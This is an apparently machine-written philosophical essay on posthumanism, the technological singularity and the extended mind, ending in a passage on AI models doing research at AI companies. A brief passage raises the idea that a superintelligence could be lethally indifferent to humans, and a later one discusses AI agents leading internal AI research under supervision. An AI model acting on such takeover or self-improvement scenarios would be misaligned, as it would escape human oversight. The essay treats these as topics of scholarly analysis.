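# Posthumanism and the technological singularity: does the human-machine boundary dissolve before superintelligence arrives?

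## What do "singularity", "posthuman" and "boundary" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised stage at which technology that creates or amplifies intelligence improves itself too fast for unaided humans to follow or foresee the results. Most accounts involve superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In the most familiar version, the system is wholly artificial. Engineers build a machine about as capable as a person, and the machine or its successors design better ones that surpass people.

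Posthumanism is a loose name for several bodies of thought about what comes after the human being, or after a certain idea of the human being. Some posthumanist writers, and some technologists, doubt that humans and machines are two separate parties, one of which will overtake the other. They argue that the two already depend on each other so heavily that the change is under way, or that there was never a clear line between them. Whether their argument works depends to a surprising degree on how they define their terms. "Singularity" has several definitions, "posthuman" can refer to a future creature or to people alive now, and writers who announce the end of the "boundary" often don't say which boundary they mean.

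### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil mean by the singularity

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in this account.

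In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000.

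Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition does not justify that certainty. By definition, the machine is better than its makers at designing machines, but the size of each later improvement remains open. If the improvements shrink quickly enough, the process levels off.

Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adopted Good's runaway and defined the singularity by its effect on prediction, as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge was a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, and he drew some of his evidence from the genre. Writers who tried to extrapolate carefully from real science had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but he reported that they now felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that it was close. He explained this by analogy with evolution.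 Animals adapt roughly at the speed of natural selection, while humans can run a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations much faster still would be about as hard for humans to anticipate as humans are for other animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought the Singularity could come through thinking computers, human-computer interfaces or improved humans. But he insisted that it required superhuman intelligence: "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches.

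The American inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasized the merging of human and machine in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology*. The jacket text calls this merger "the essence of the Singularity", a phrase Vinge had used for something different. The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes the merger in more detail. Computing gets cheaper, biologists understand the body better, and engineers learn to work at smaller scales. Eventually nanotechnology, or molecular-scale engineering, lets people extend their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud" and gives them millions of times the computing power that biology did. Kurzweil expects this around 2045, as part of a longer history that he divides into six stages.

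Kurzweil also warns against taking the word "singularity" literally. A quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous after a century but is always finite. A mathematical singularity needs something like 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as the time t approaches the date T. Kurzweil claims only the first kind of growth. He keeps the word as a metaphor for a shift too large for present minds to comprehend, but adds that as it happens, we "will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". So on Kurzweil's account, Vinge's wall blocks the view of people as they are now, but those who merge with machines would still see ahead.

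Each of these is easy to imagine without the others. Machines might design their successors for fifty years, each a modest and well-documented advance on the last, until they far surpassed any person. Good's machine would then exist, but observers could have followed the whole process. A tightly networked group of people might become superhumanly capable, which could bring Vinge's wall without any ultraintelligent machine. Kurzweil's merger could happen under close human direction, with no machine in charge of designing anything.

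The choice of definition also affects whether it makes sense to ask what comes first. If the singularity is the merger of humans and machines, the boundary between them cannot dissolve before the singularity, because the two are the same event. Machine superintelligence is therefore a more sensible reference point, since both sides can recognise it as a separate event. In Kurzweil's forecast, the best-known prediction of merger, superintelligence comes first. The publisher's outline of his 2024 book has AI passing human levels by the end of the 2020s and becoming superintelligent during the 2030s, with people connecting their brains directly to AI by 2045.

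### Eden's two scenarios

Amnon Eden, of the London thinktank Sapience Project, took seriously the possibility that the term "singularity" is incoherent, and spent several years collecting singularity arguments and rebuttals to them. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that the careful accounts, despite their variety, share a core of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means growth at a rising rate in a quantity such as intelligence, computations per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point in history beyond which people cannot foresee events, much as an outside observer cannot see past the event horizon of a black hole. The turning point might last hours or decades. Superintelligence, in Eden's usage, is the level at which ordinary measures such as IQ scores are no longer meaningful. Kurzweil's account doesn't quite fit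 this core, because he describes smooth growth and expects enhanced people to keep pace with it.

More usefully, Eden found that singularity claims describe one of two very different scenarios, which critics and journalists regularly mix up. The first is artificial superintelligence, in which software minds surpass humans. The second is posthuman superintelligence, in which human biology merges with technology and the superintelligent beings are descendants of people alive today. Posthuman superintelligence would come through intelligence amplification, which raises human intelligence by joining people to tools, networks or implants instead of building a separate machine mind. Good's argument belongs to the artificial scenario and Kurzweil's to the posthuman one. Vinge allowed for both, and thought amplification was probably easier because the hardest development problems are already solved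 in humans.

Eden described a race between the scenarios and did not treat them as mutually exclusive. He summed up the race with a question from the philosopher David Pearce: "Will our successors be our descendants?"

Eden also observed that writers usually present the artificial scenario as a catastrophe and the posthuman one as a deliverance from disease, ageing and hunger. This is a fair description of the literature, but neither expectation follows from how the superintelligence would arise. Eden himself wrote that either kind of superintelligence might be lethally indifferent to ordinary humans, as people have been to the animals they farm or hunt, so anyone who remains unenhanced has reason to worry about both scenarios.

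A harder problem is that the two scenarios become difficult to tell apart at the extreme. If Kurzweil's figures are right, a person whose computing power has grown a millionfold does about one millionth of the computing with the original brain. That person could be described as a human with a very large extension or as a machine with a small human part. Eden's division works well for sorting the arguments people now make, but it has no clear point at which the posthuman scenario ends and the artificial one begins. Posthumanists direct their reply at this gap.

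### Who or what is "posthuman"?

Three schools of thought use the word, and they want different things from it.

Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to exceed their present biological limits. Kurzweil is its most widely read advocate, and the jacket of his 2005 book promises a civilisation that will let people "transcend our biological limitations and amplify our creativity". Transhumanists use "posthuman" to mean what a person becomes after exceeding those limits.

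Critical posthumanism is the view that the self-contained, autonomous "human" of humanism was always a mistaken picture. The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter, in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, writes that it concerns "the ongoing deconstruction and critique of humanism" and leaves aside the question of what might replace human beings. He attributes the confusion between the camps to two meanings of the word "posthumanism". It can mean talk about the posthuman, a figure who arrives after us, or thinking that comes after human*ism*, the tradition that treated humans as radically different from animals and objects. Herbrechter belongs to the second camp and writes as an opponent of the first when he describes transhumanists as people who want to be technological angels.

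The philosopher David Roden uses "speculative posthumanism" to mean the claim that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through technical alteration. Like the transhumanists, he is interested in real future beings, but he does not say that anybody ought to become one. In a separate thesis, about "disconnection", he describes when such beings would have left the human world.

A reader who meets the word "posthuman" therefore has to check its tense. Transhumanists and Roden use it for beings who do not exist yet. Many critical posthumanists use it for a condition that people are in already. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles put the past tense into the title of her book *How We Became Posthuman*. Herbrechter reports a further use in the work of the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, on which people whom humanism never counted as fully human may already be posthuman in a political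 sense, with no technology involved. Vinge's subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, has a different sense again, a period in which humans are no longer the leading intelligence. The sentence "we are already posthuman" can be true in Braidotti's sense and tell us nothing at all about whether superintelligence is close. (Herbrechter even has his own "singularities", a term from the philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy for individual beings, each one of a kind. It has no connection with Good or Vinge.)

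The central idea in the critical camp is entanglement, the mutual dependence of humans and technology in which each shapes what the other can do. Herbrechter, a leading critic of the human-machine divide, holds that humans became what they are through entanglement with biological, technical and other partners. But he calls cyborgisation, the turning of humans into organisms with machine parts, a powerful metaphor and doubts that it is literally happening. He also thinks that a living body needs some separateness from its surroundings to be an individual at all. He therefore rejects the divide as a matter of definition but still expects human bodies to stay roughly as they are. These views are consistent if he is talking about two different boundaries, one in the definition of the human and one around the physical body.

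### Three boundaries

The names used below for the boundaries are working terms and do not come from any of the writers above.

The conceptual boundary is the line between human and machine as each is defined. Philosophers dispute it, and they could show by argument that it never existed. The functional boundary is the line between what a person does and what a machine does in a shared task. It shifts as habits and software change, sometimes within a month. The bodily boundary is the physical line between nervous system and device, and crossing it usually requires surgery.

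A person might have a cochlear implant, carry a phone and write with the help of a chatbot. The implant turns sound into electrical pulses and delivers them to the auditory nerve through electrodes in the inner ear, so it has plainly crossed the bodily boundary. The division of labour is still clear, because the device converts the sound and the person listens. Hardly anyone would think the implant makes its wearer less human or more of a machine.

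The chatbot has no physical connection to the user's nervous system. Suppose she uses it to write a difficult letter to a landlord. She types a complaint, the program returns a draft, and she cuts half of it and asks for a firmer tone. The fourth draft contains an argument that was in neither her notes nor the first draft. By the end she may be unable to say which ideas were hers. The functional boundary has blurred badly, while the bodily one is intact. She would probably still say without hesitation that she and the program are two different kinds of thing.

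The phone stores her appointments and she looks them up, so it is clear which of them does what, and she can leave it on the kitchen table. But according to the extended mind thesis in philosophy, things outside the head can be parts of a person's mind when they are coupled to it in the right way. If the thesis is right and her phone meets that condition, some of her memory is in the phone. The conceptual boundary would then dissolve even though she has had no surgery and her role and the phone's remain distinct.

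Each device therefore challenges a different boundary, and success in crossing one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a thousand more cochlear implants would not show that people and chatbots think as a unit, and a sound argument for the extended mind would not bring a brain implant closer to clinical use.

The three also relate differently to time. Functional and bodily boundaries can weaken by degrees, and in principle someone could date the change. A conceptual boundary that rested on a mistake did not dissolve in any particular year, so "before superintelligence" is an odd thing to say about it. What can change is whether people go on believing in it. The question of whether the human-machine boundary dissolves before superintelligence arrives is therefore really three questions:

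- Conceptual: did a defensible definition ever separate humans from their machines, and if one did, will it fail before a machine far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking?
- Functional: will people and machines come to share their thinking so closely that nobody can say who did what, before machines can do nearly all of it better alone?
- Bodily: will devices join the human nervous system closely enough to raise human intelligence substantially before a wholly artificial superintelligence exists?

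## Were humans ever separate from their technology?

The case that no definition ever separated humans from their machines is spread across feminist theory, literary criticism, philosophy of mind and the study of human evolution. Assembled from those places, it has four premises:

1. The "human" that people contrast with machines is a self-contained, autonomous individual.
2. No actual person fits that description, because people depend on tools and other organisms for nearly everything they do.
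3. Some of those tools are parts of people's minds, in the same sense that memory is.
4. People have lived this way for as long as there have been people.

If all of this is true, humans have always been part technology, and there was never a boundary between humans and machines. But few writers defend every premise, and some of the most quoted writers claim less than their readers think.

### Haraway, Hayles and the self-contained human

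Donna Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto* (2016), an essay first published in 1985, is a common starting point. Haraway, an American feminist theorist trained in biology, defined a cyborg as "a hybrid of machine and organism" and said that everyone had become one. She called the cyborg an ironic political myth and hoped it would persuade American socialists and feminists to stop defending an imagined natural body against technology.

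Haraway argued that several boundaries had broken down. Language, tool use and social behaviour no longer convincingly divided humans from other animals. Machines had blurred the difference between things that develop by themselves and things that somebody designs. Microelectronic devices had become so small and common that people could hardly see where the machinery was.

Haraway dates the breakdown of the boundary between organism and machine to the late twentieth century. She writes that earlier machines "were not self-moving, self-designing, autonomous", and that it was paranoid to think otherwise. On her account, the boundary was once reasonable to draw, and technology later undermined it. She also wanted people to take responsibility for how they construct boundaries, which would be an odd request if boundaries were mere illusions. Her account therefore doesn't support the claim that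 humans were *always* cyborgs.

The anthropologist Farman (2020), in *human*, observes that devices and creatures "from bacteria to pacemakers" live and work inside a body that people once imagined as sealed by its skin. Some of this mixing is ordinary biology, since bacteria lived in human bodies long before pacemakers existed.

In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) took her fuller description of the "human" under attack from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, whose "possessive individual" owns himself and his abilities and owes society nothing for them. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke had imagined such people living in a state of nature before there were markets. Self-ownership had to come first, since a man can sell his labour for wages only if he already owns it. Macpherson answered that market societies had invented the state of nature in retrospect, so the supposedly natural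 individual was a product of the market. In her conclusion, Hayles added that this conception had only ever applied to the fraction of humanity with enough wealth, power and leisure to see themselves that way.

Macpherson's argument is a good case against defining humans by self-ownership. It removes the line between humans and machines only if that line depended on self-ownership, and most people don't rely on Locke to tell the two apart. A definition could instead use birth, metabolism or descent from other humans, none of which the argument challenges.

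Hayles describes the posthuman as a point of view built on four assumptions. Patterns of information matter more than the material that carries them. Consciousness is a minor part of mental life, mistaken for the whole. The body is the first prosthesis a person learns to operate, so adding others continues a process that began before birth. The assumption she considers most important is that there is no essential difference between a living body and a computer simulation, so a human being can join seamlessly with intelligent machines.

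Hayles was far from endorsing the whole list. She writes that the book began when she read the roboticist Hans Moravec's fantasy of a robot surgeon that strips away a brain layer by layer and copies it into a computer, where the patient wakes up feeling the same as before. It struck her as a nightmare. She thinks that what a mind can do depends on its body, so she rejects the idea that a mind could move to a different material and stay the same. She is open to joining humans and machines, but only if bodies remain part of it.

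Hayles's best-known statement of how human and machine are joined comes at the end of the prologue. She asks the reader to imagine playing Alan Turing's imitation game, sitting at a pair of computer terminals and trying to work out from typed answers alone which of two hidden parties is human and which is a machine. Whatever the reader decides, Hayles writes, "you have already become posthuman", because the reader's will and perception now run through a circuit that includes the machine. That seems too quick. The terminal controls what the reader can know about the hidden parties, but a letterbox would do the same if the answers came by post, and that doesn't seem enough to make the reader posthuman.

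Hayles may partly agree. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Love & Philosophy, she said she had meant her title with "a healthy dose of irony", and called the suggestion that everyone had already become posthuman "a gross simplification". In *We Are Already Post-Human* (2026), Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, nonetheless attributes that view to her. He was summarising another podcast, and he also repeats the technology writer Kevin Kelly's claim that we are already in the singularity. The two accounts of Hayles's view are compatible if "posthuman" means that a certain idea of the human no longer holds up, but they conflict if it means that people have turned into something else.

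Gardels reports that Hayles now holds that the autonomous human never existed, because people have always lived in a web of relations with their surroundings. Hayles's examples are that people would die without their gut bacteria, and that today they also depend on chips, routers and other computational media. If these media all failed at once, nobody could fly aeroplanes, move food or run the stock market.

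Hayles calls such arrangements "cognitive assemblages", in which humans and nonhumans share both the thinking and the deciding. On a passenger flight, for example, the pilots, air traffic controllers, autopilot and collision-warning system each interpret some information and act on it, and none of them flies the route alone. To count the autopilot as a participant, Hayles needs a broad notion of cognition. In unSILOed's *Episode 649*, a podcast interview, she separates cognition from consciousness and treats cognition as the interpretation of information in a context where it has meaning. In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles (2025) accordingly places bacteria, plants, animals, humans and some forms of AI in one "integrated cognitive framework".

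People do depend on their technology, and that dependence rules out the self-sufficient individual. But it weakens the human-machine distinction less than Hayles's language suggests. People have depended on their gut bacteria for longer and more completely than on any router, yet nobody concludes that there is no difference between a person and a bacterium. Since dependence doesn't make two things the same kind of thing, an argument against the distinction must also show that a tool can be part of the person who uses it.

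### How a notebook could be part of a mind

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) tried to show that thinking can extend into the tools people use, starting with the computer game Tetris. Players fit falling shapes into gaps at the bottom of the screen, and they can rotate a shape in their heads or by pressing a button. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including 200 to select it. They also found that players often press the button to learn whether a shape will fit, before deciding where to put it. They called this an "epistemic action", one that changes the world to help with thinking.

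Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They expect readers to agree that the implant's work is part of the player's thinking. But the button and the computer do the same work in the same order, except that part of it happens outside the head. Denying that their work is part of the player's thinking for that reason would assume the point in dispute.

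From this they draw a general rule, known as the parity principle. Suppose some part of the world does a job that we would readily call part of a thought process if it happened in the head. Then, they argue, that part of the world *is* part of the thought process. Chalmers recalls in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* that Clark gave him a draft containing both the Tetris case and the principle in March 1995. (A note under the title of the published paper explains that the authors appear in order of their degree of belief in its thesis. Clark comes first.)

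The principle only requires treating the implant and the button alike. Someone who is sure that pressing a button is not thinking can satisfy it by denying that using the implant is thinking either. Clark and Chalmers need readers to be more confident that using the implant is thinking than that pressing the button is not. Many readers probably are, though perhaps only because the implant is inside the skull.

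They also wanted to show that beliefs can lie outside the head, which the philosopher Brie Gertler considers the more contentious step. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, where he writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street.

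Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind, since most of what a person believes is out of mind at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry, like Inga's stored memory, is there when needed and guides action. Saying that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook would add an extra step to every explanation of his behaviour, and nobody adds such a step about Inga's memory.

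They also describe Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. If the two men have different beliefs, the difference can't be in their heads.

Clark and Chalmers go through some obvious differences between Otto and Inga. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, or she might drink too much. Otto's access to his information is slow, but a person whose biological memory was slow would still have beliefs. Otto has to look at his information, but so does the Terminator, whose memories appear as text in his field of vision, and film audiences don't doubt that he remembers things.

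Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are unsure about the last feature, since a person might pick up a belief subliminally. The others are "crucial", and the case for calling the information a belief weakens as they do. Opening a guidebook once does not make its contents part of a tourist's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet would probably lack several of the features for most users, and the same test now applies to AI assistants. But they were willing to include other people, such as a spouse who reliably remembers names for a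 forgetful partner.

The philosopher Wheeler, discussing Clark's later work, states the thesis as the claim that the physical machinery of mind *sometimes* extends beyond skull and skin. Otto's notebook may meet the strict criteria on the list, but the routers and stock exchanges in Hayles's assemblages mostly do not, because nobody consults them before acting or has consciously approved what is in them. So the extended mind thesis shows at most that a few well-used and well-trusted things belong to a few people's minds, not that people have merged with their technology in general.

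### The pencil that thinks

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have been the most persistent critics of the thesis, in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and in later work. They accuse its defenders of confusing being coupled to a mind with being part of one. They mock the inference by asking why a pencil thought that two plus two equals four, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. Close, constant interaction is common in nature and usually doesn't show that one thing is part of another, just as the heart pumps blood through the kidneys without filtering it.

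Adams and Aizawa therefore ask what makes a process cognitive, and they give two answers that exclude Otto's notebook. The first concerns meaning. The ink marks "53rd Street" mean something only because English speakers have agreed on it, while a brain state, they hold, has its meaning without any such agreement. The second concerns how human memory works. People remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, for example. Notebooks show no such pattern, so a psychologist who studied Otto and his notebook as a single memory system would find that it had very little in common with Inga's memory.

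Clark replied that nobody had said the pencil thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, and no one infers that neurons are outside the mind. The test is whether the larger system thinks and whether the item contributes to that thinking. He addressed meaning by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed text for later use. The print would have its meaning by convention, as Otto's writing does, yet it would be strange to deny that the Martians remember what they read.

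The reply answers the pencil objection and shows that coupling alone was never meant to be sufficient, which is why Clark and Chalmers listed conditions. But it doesn't settle how closely Otto's notebook must resemble Inga's memory. His notebook entry counts as a belief if a belief only has to store information and guide action, but not if it must also have the detailed features of human memory.

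This is a choice between definitions. Clark and Chalmers recommend using the word "belief" so that it covers Otto's case, because the wider notion is more unified and explains more. They say openly that they are not describing how people already use the word. Their reason for adopting the definition is respectable, but their premise is still a proposal, and a reader can reasonably decline it.

Even if the argument is right, it only moves the edge of Otto's mind from his skin to the cover of his notebook. The mind is still Otto's, and every condition on the list is about what he consults or accepts. A machine that works without anyone consulting it is as separate from Otto as before.

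### Lenoir's first singularity

Clark later argued, in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), that people are cyborgs by nature, with or without implants, because human brains are unusually ready to build outside resources into their own routines. Clark and Chalmers had already presented an early form of this idea in the 1998 paper, where they compare a thinker with a fish, which swims as well as it does partly by exploiting swirls in the water, including some it makes with its own tail. Similarly, children grow up surrounded by words, and their brains develop to use them.

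In the National Humanities Center's *Contemplating Singularity* (2009), the historian of science Timothy Lenoir took up Clark's phrase "We have always been cyborgs" and looked to prehistory for when humans became cyborgs. He found an answer in the work of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who thinks symbols separate humans from other apes. Deacon borrowed his terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. An icon refers by likeness, as a portrait does. An index refers by a physical connection, as smoke does to fire. A symbol refers by convention and through its relations to other signs, so it can stand for something nobody can point to.

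Deacon argues that early hominids who used stone tools could gain a great deal by hunting, but to live that way they had to regulate who mated with whom and who provided for whom. That required promises which the whole group recognised. Because a promise has no location or physical form, calls and postures could not express one, but even crude symbols could. On this view, an australopithecine with roughly the abilities of a modern chimpanzee took the first step toward symbolic communication to solve a social problem.

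Biological change then followed cultural change. Once a group relied on symbols, individuals who handled them well had an advantage, and natural selection favoured a larger prefrontal cortex and finer control of speech. This is Baldwinian evolution, in which learned behaviour changes the conditions under which later generations evolve. Languages also adapted to their users. Deacon compares language to a parasite that colonises brains, an analogy that Lenoir finds useful but too extreme. Lenoir calls the move to using symbols the first "human singularity". He adds that brains have changed little since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and that writing, external records and now the internet have continued the same process.

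Deacon's claim about promises is hard to test because mating agreements leave no fossils, and the oldest widely accepted symbolic objects, such as engraved ochre from South Africa, come more than two million years after the change he wants to explain. The broader idea that brains and culture shaped each other over a very long time does not depend on this claim.

But Lenoir's evidence is mostly about language, and it supports his claim about cyborgs only if language counts as a technology. If the term is that broad, it is hardly surprising that humans never lived without technology. "Machine" is a much narrower word, and our species did not evolve with computers as it did with speech.

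His use of the word "singularity" is also awkward. If there was a first singularity, the ancestors of chimpanzees did not take part in it, and chimpanzees now live wherever humans let them. That precedent is closer to Vinge's fears than to a reassuring story of continuous partnership.

### A change of subject?

A reader who commented under Lenoir's essay called it "something of a bait-and-switch" because the opening paragraphs promised a discussion of intelligent machines that surpass humans, but Lenoir then dropped the matter and redefined the human as already a cyborg. The reader asked whether this meant that transhumanists were wrong about what they hoped for or feared, or that people would transcend themselves whether or not superintelligent machines appeared.

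The complaint is fair, and Lenoir's own wording supports it, since he proposes to "circumvent" the issue of humanity's replacement by machines. Even if every premise in the argument is true and humans are already cyborgs, that doesn't make it less likely that engineers will switch on a superintelligent machine next year, or that it will overtake us. Neither the history of symbols nor Otto's notebook helps us predict how such a machine would treat people.

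Herbrechter dismisses as "facile" the idea that people used to be human and are now becoming posthuman through technology. Critical posthumanists like him change the subject deliberately. That choice is defensible, but it gives them no grounds for telling people who worry about superintelligence that they are confused. Roden's concept of the Wide Human, the whole network of people, tools and institutions, shows that one can accept that humans and technology are entangled and still ask whether something might leave that network.

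The argument is still right that the self-contained individual is a poor model of any real person, and this matters in practice. Clark and Chalmers point out that if a notebook is part of Otto, interfering with it may be as serious as interfering with him.

The argument also exposes a gap in the usual definition of superintelligence, which compares a machine with "the best humans" without specifying what tools the humans may use. A pocket calculator easily beats a mathematician who has no pencil, so a sensible comparison lets people keep their ordinary equipment. But if that equipment includes the machine being tested, whatever the machine achieves also counts as a human achievement, and superintelligence becomes impossible by definition. Anyone testing whether machines have surpassed people therefore still has to draw a line between the two, at least for that comparison.

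## Does human-machine entanglement already supply what a singularity needs?

The arguments about symbols and notebooks leave Good's machine untouched. A bolder argument holds that people and machines, working together, already are the runaway process that Good and Vinge described. It has three premises:

1. A singularity needs a system that improves its own intelligence.
2. That system may consist of people and machines together.
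3. Such a system exists and is improving itself.

On this view, a singularity does not require a machine that can operate without people. The argument concerns the functional boundary between humans and machines, so it does not depend on implants or a new definition of the human.

But the first premise states only a necessary condition for a singularity, just as oxygen is necessary for a fire but doesn't start one. Concluding that a singularity is under way also requires showing that each improvement speeds up the next, and by enough that unaided people eventually can't follow the changes.

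### Vinge's four routes

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. Interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain. People are working parts of the system in the network and interface routes. In the network route, no individual has to become cleverer, because the superhuman entity is the whole network.

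Vinge thought that most people developing intelligence amplification did not recognise it as such. In his view, every improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on raised their intelligence a little above its natural level. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

He also suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to find out what a person can add to a program that already beats almost everyone. He proposed that designers of office networks treat a group at work as a "combination organism". He saw the fastest progress in the internet, which he thought "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

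Vinge's definition is good support for the premise that the system may be mixed, because it requires superhuman intelligence but doesn't specify what it must be made of. But he used "amplification" for any gain, however small, and kept "Singularity" for a runaway. In 1993, his example of a PhD with a workstation was amplification but plainly not a Singularity. People who cite search engines and smartphones as proof that the singularity has begun are confusing the two.

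### The plural intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three members of a Google research team, give the fullest recent version of the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the usual picture of a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. In their view, intelligence has many dimensions and depends on relations between thinkers. They also doubt that "human scale" means much as a standard, because human intelligence is already a property of groups.

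They support this with a history of earlier "intelligence explosions", which they describe as new social units of thinking appearing. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of this shared intelligence into institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the wider economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

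Large language models come next in the series, because developers train them on the accumulated writing of human societies. Evans and colleagues expect the next social unit to be the "centaur", a composite of humans and AI systems. One person might direct many AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), or one AI system might serve many people. A person could join and leave several such groups in a day. The agents can copy themselves, hand parts of a problem to the copies and combine the results. Evans and colleagues compare the growth of intelligence in such a society to the growth of a city, and much of their essay concerns the institutions it would need. They conclude that "in a very real sense, the intelligence explosion is already here".

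Good used "explosion" to mean a feedback loop, but Evans and colleagues use it to mean the arrival of a new kind of thinking unit, which can then stay much the same. Mesopotamian scribes wrote in cuneiform for about three thousand years, and their grain accounts did not lead to better accounts at an increasing rate. The explosion can therefore be "already here" in the new sense without the runaway feedback Good described.

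The essay includes no measurement of a feedback loop. Its main experimental evidence is instead about how certain AI models reason.

### What happens inside a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Evans and colleagues describe this working as a debate among distinct perspectives. They rely on an earlier study that two of them co-wrote, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), in which Kim, Lai and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary chat models.

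Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the working and counted four features of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, disagreements and reconciliations. Questions with answers appeared in DeepSeek-R1's working about 34 percentage points more often than in the working of the most closely related chat model, and changes of viewpoint about 21 points more often. Both figures are adjusted for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's working.

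An AI judge might find voices where there are none, so Kim and colleagues tested one on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers were close to the true numbers. It matched words to speakers with 82% accuracy when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

The researchers used much smaller models to test whether the conversational style *causes* better answers. In one with 8 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion), they found an internal feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" Amplifying this feature while the model worked on a number puzzle raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

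They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of puzzle, and conversational features became more common even though they rewarded it only for correct, properly formatted answers. A copy first trained on examples of dialogue learned faster than one first trained on monologues, reaching 38% accuracy after 40 training steps compared with 28%. A model with neither kind of initial training eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one.

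These results are interesting, but they don't fully support the claim by Evans and colleagues that conversational structure causes frontier models' advantage on hard problems. The experiments that could show causation used small models and mostly one arithmetic game, and the evidence for large models is only a statistical association. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the models' reasoning is a real exchange between simulated people or one system's imitation of an exchange.

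Even a stronger result would be awkward for a theory of entanglement, because no human takes part in these debates. If good reasoning is social, but a model can simulate all the participants it requires, then human collaborators become less necessary. The study is therefore at least as consistent with Good's solitary machine as with a city of human-machine centaurs.

### Who does the research at AI companies?

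A company that uses AI to build AI is a better place to look for a system that improves its own intelligence. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that the index uses a six-level scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use without help.

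Anthropic rated 26% of the work at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at level 5. At any one time, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

By subtraction, close to two thirds of the work was at level 3, where a person directs closely and the AI does much of the labour. This roughly fits the entanglement argument, since neither the person nor the AI was doing most of the research alone.

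The method calls for some caution because Anthropic used its own product, Claude, to evaluate Claude. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

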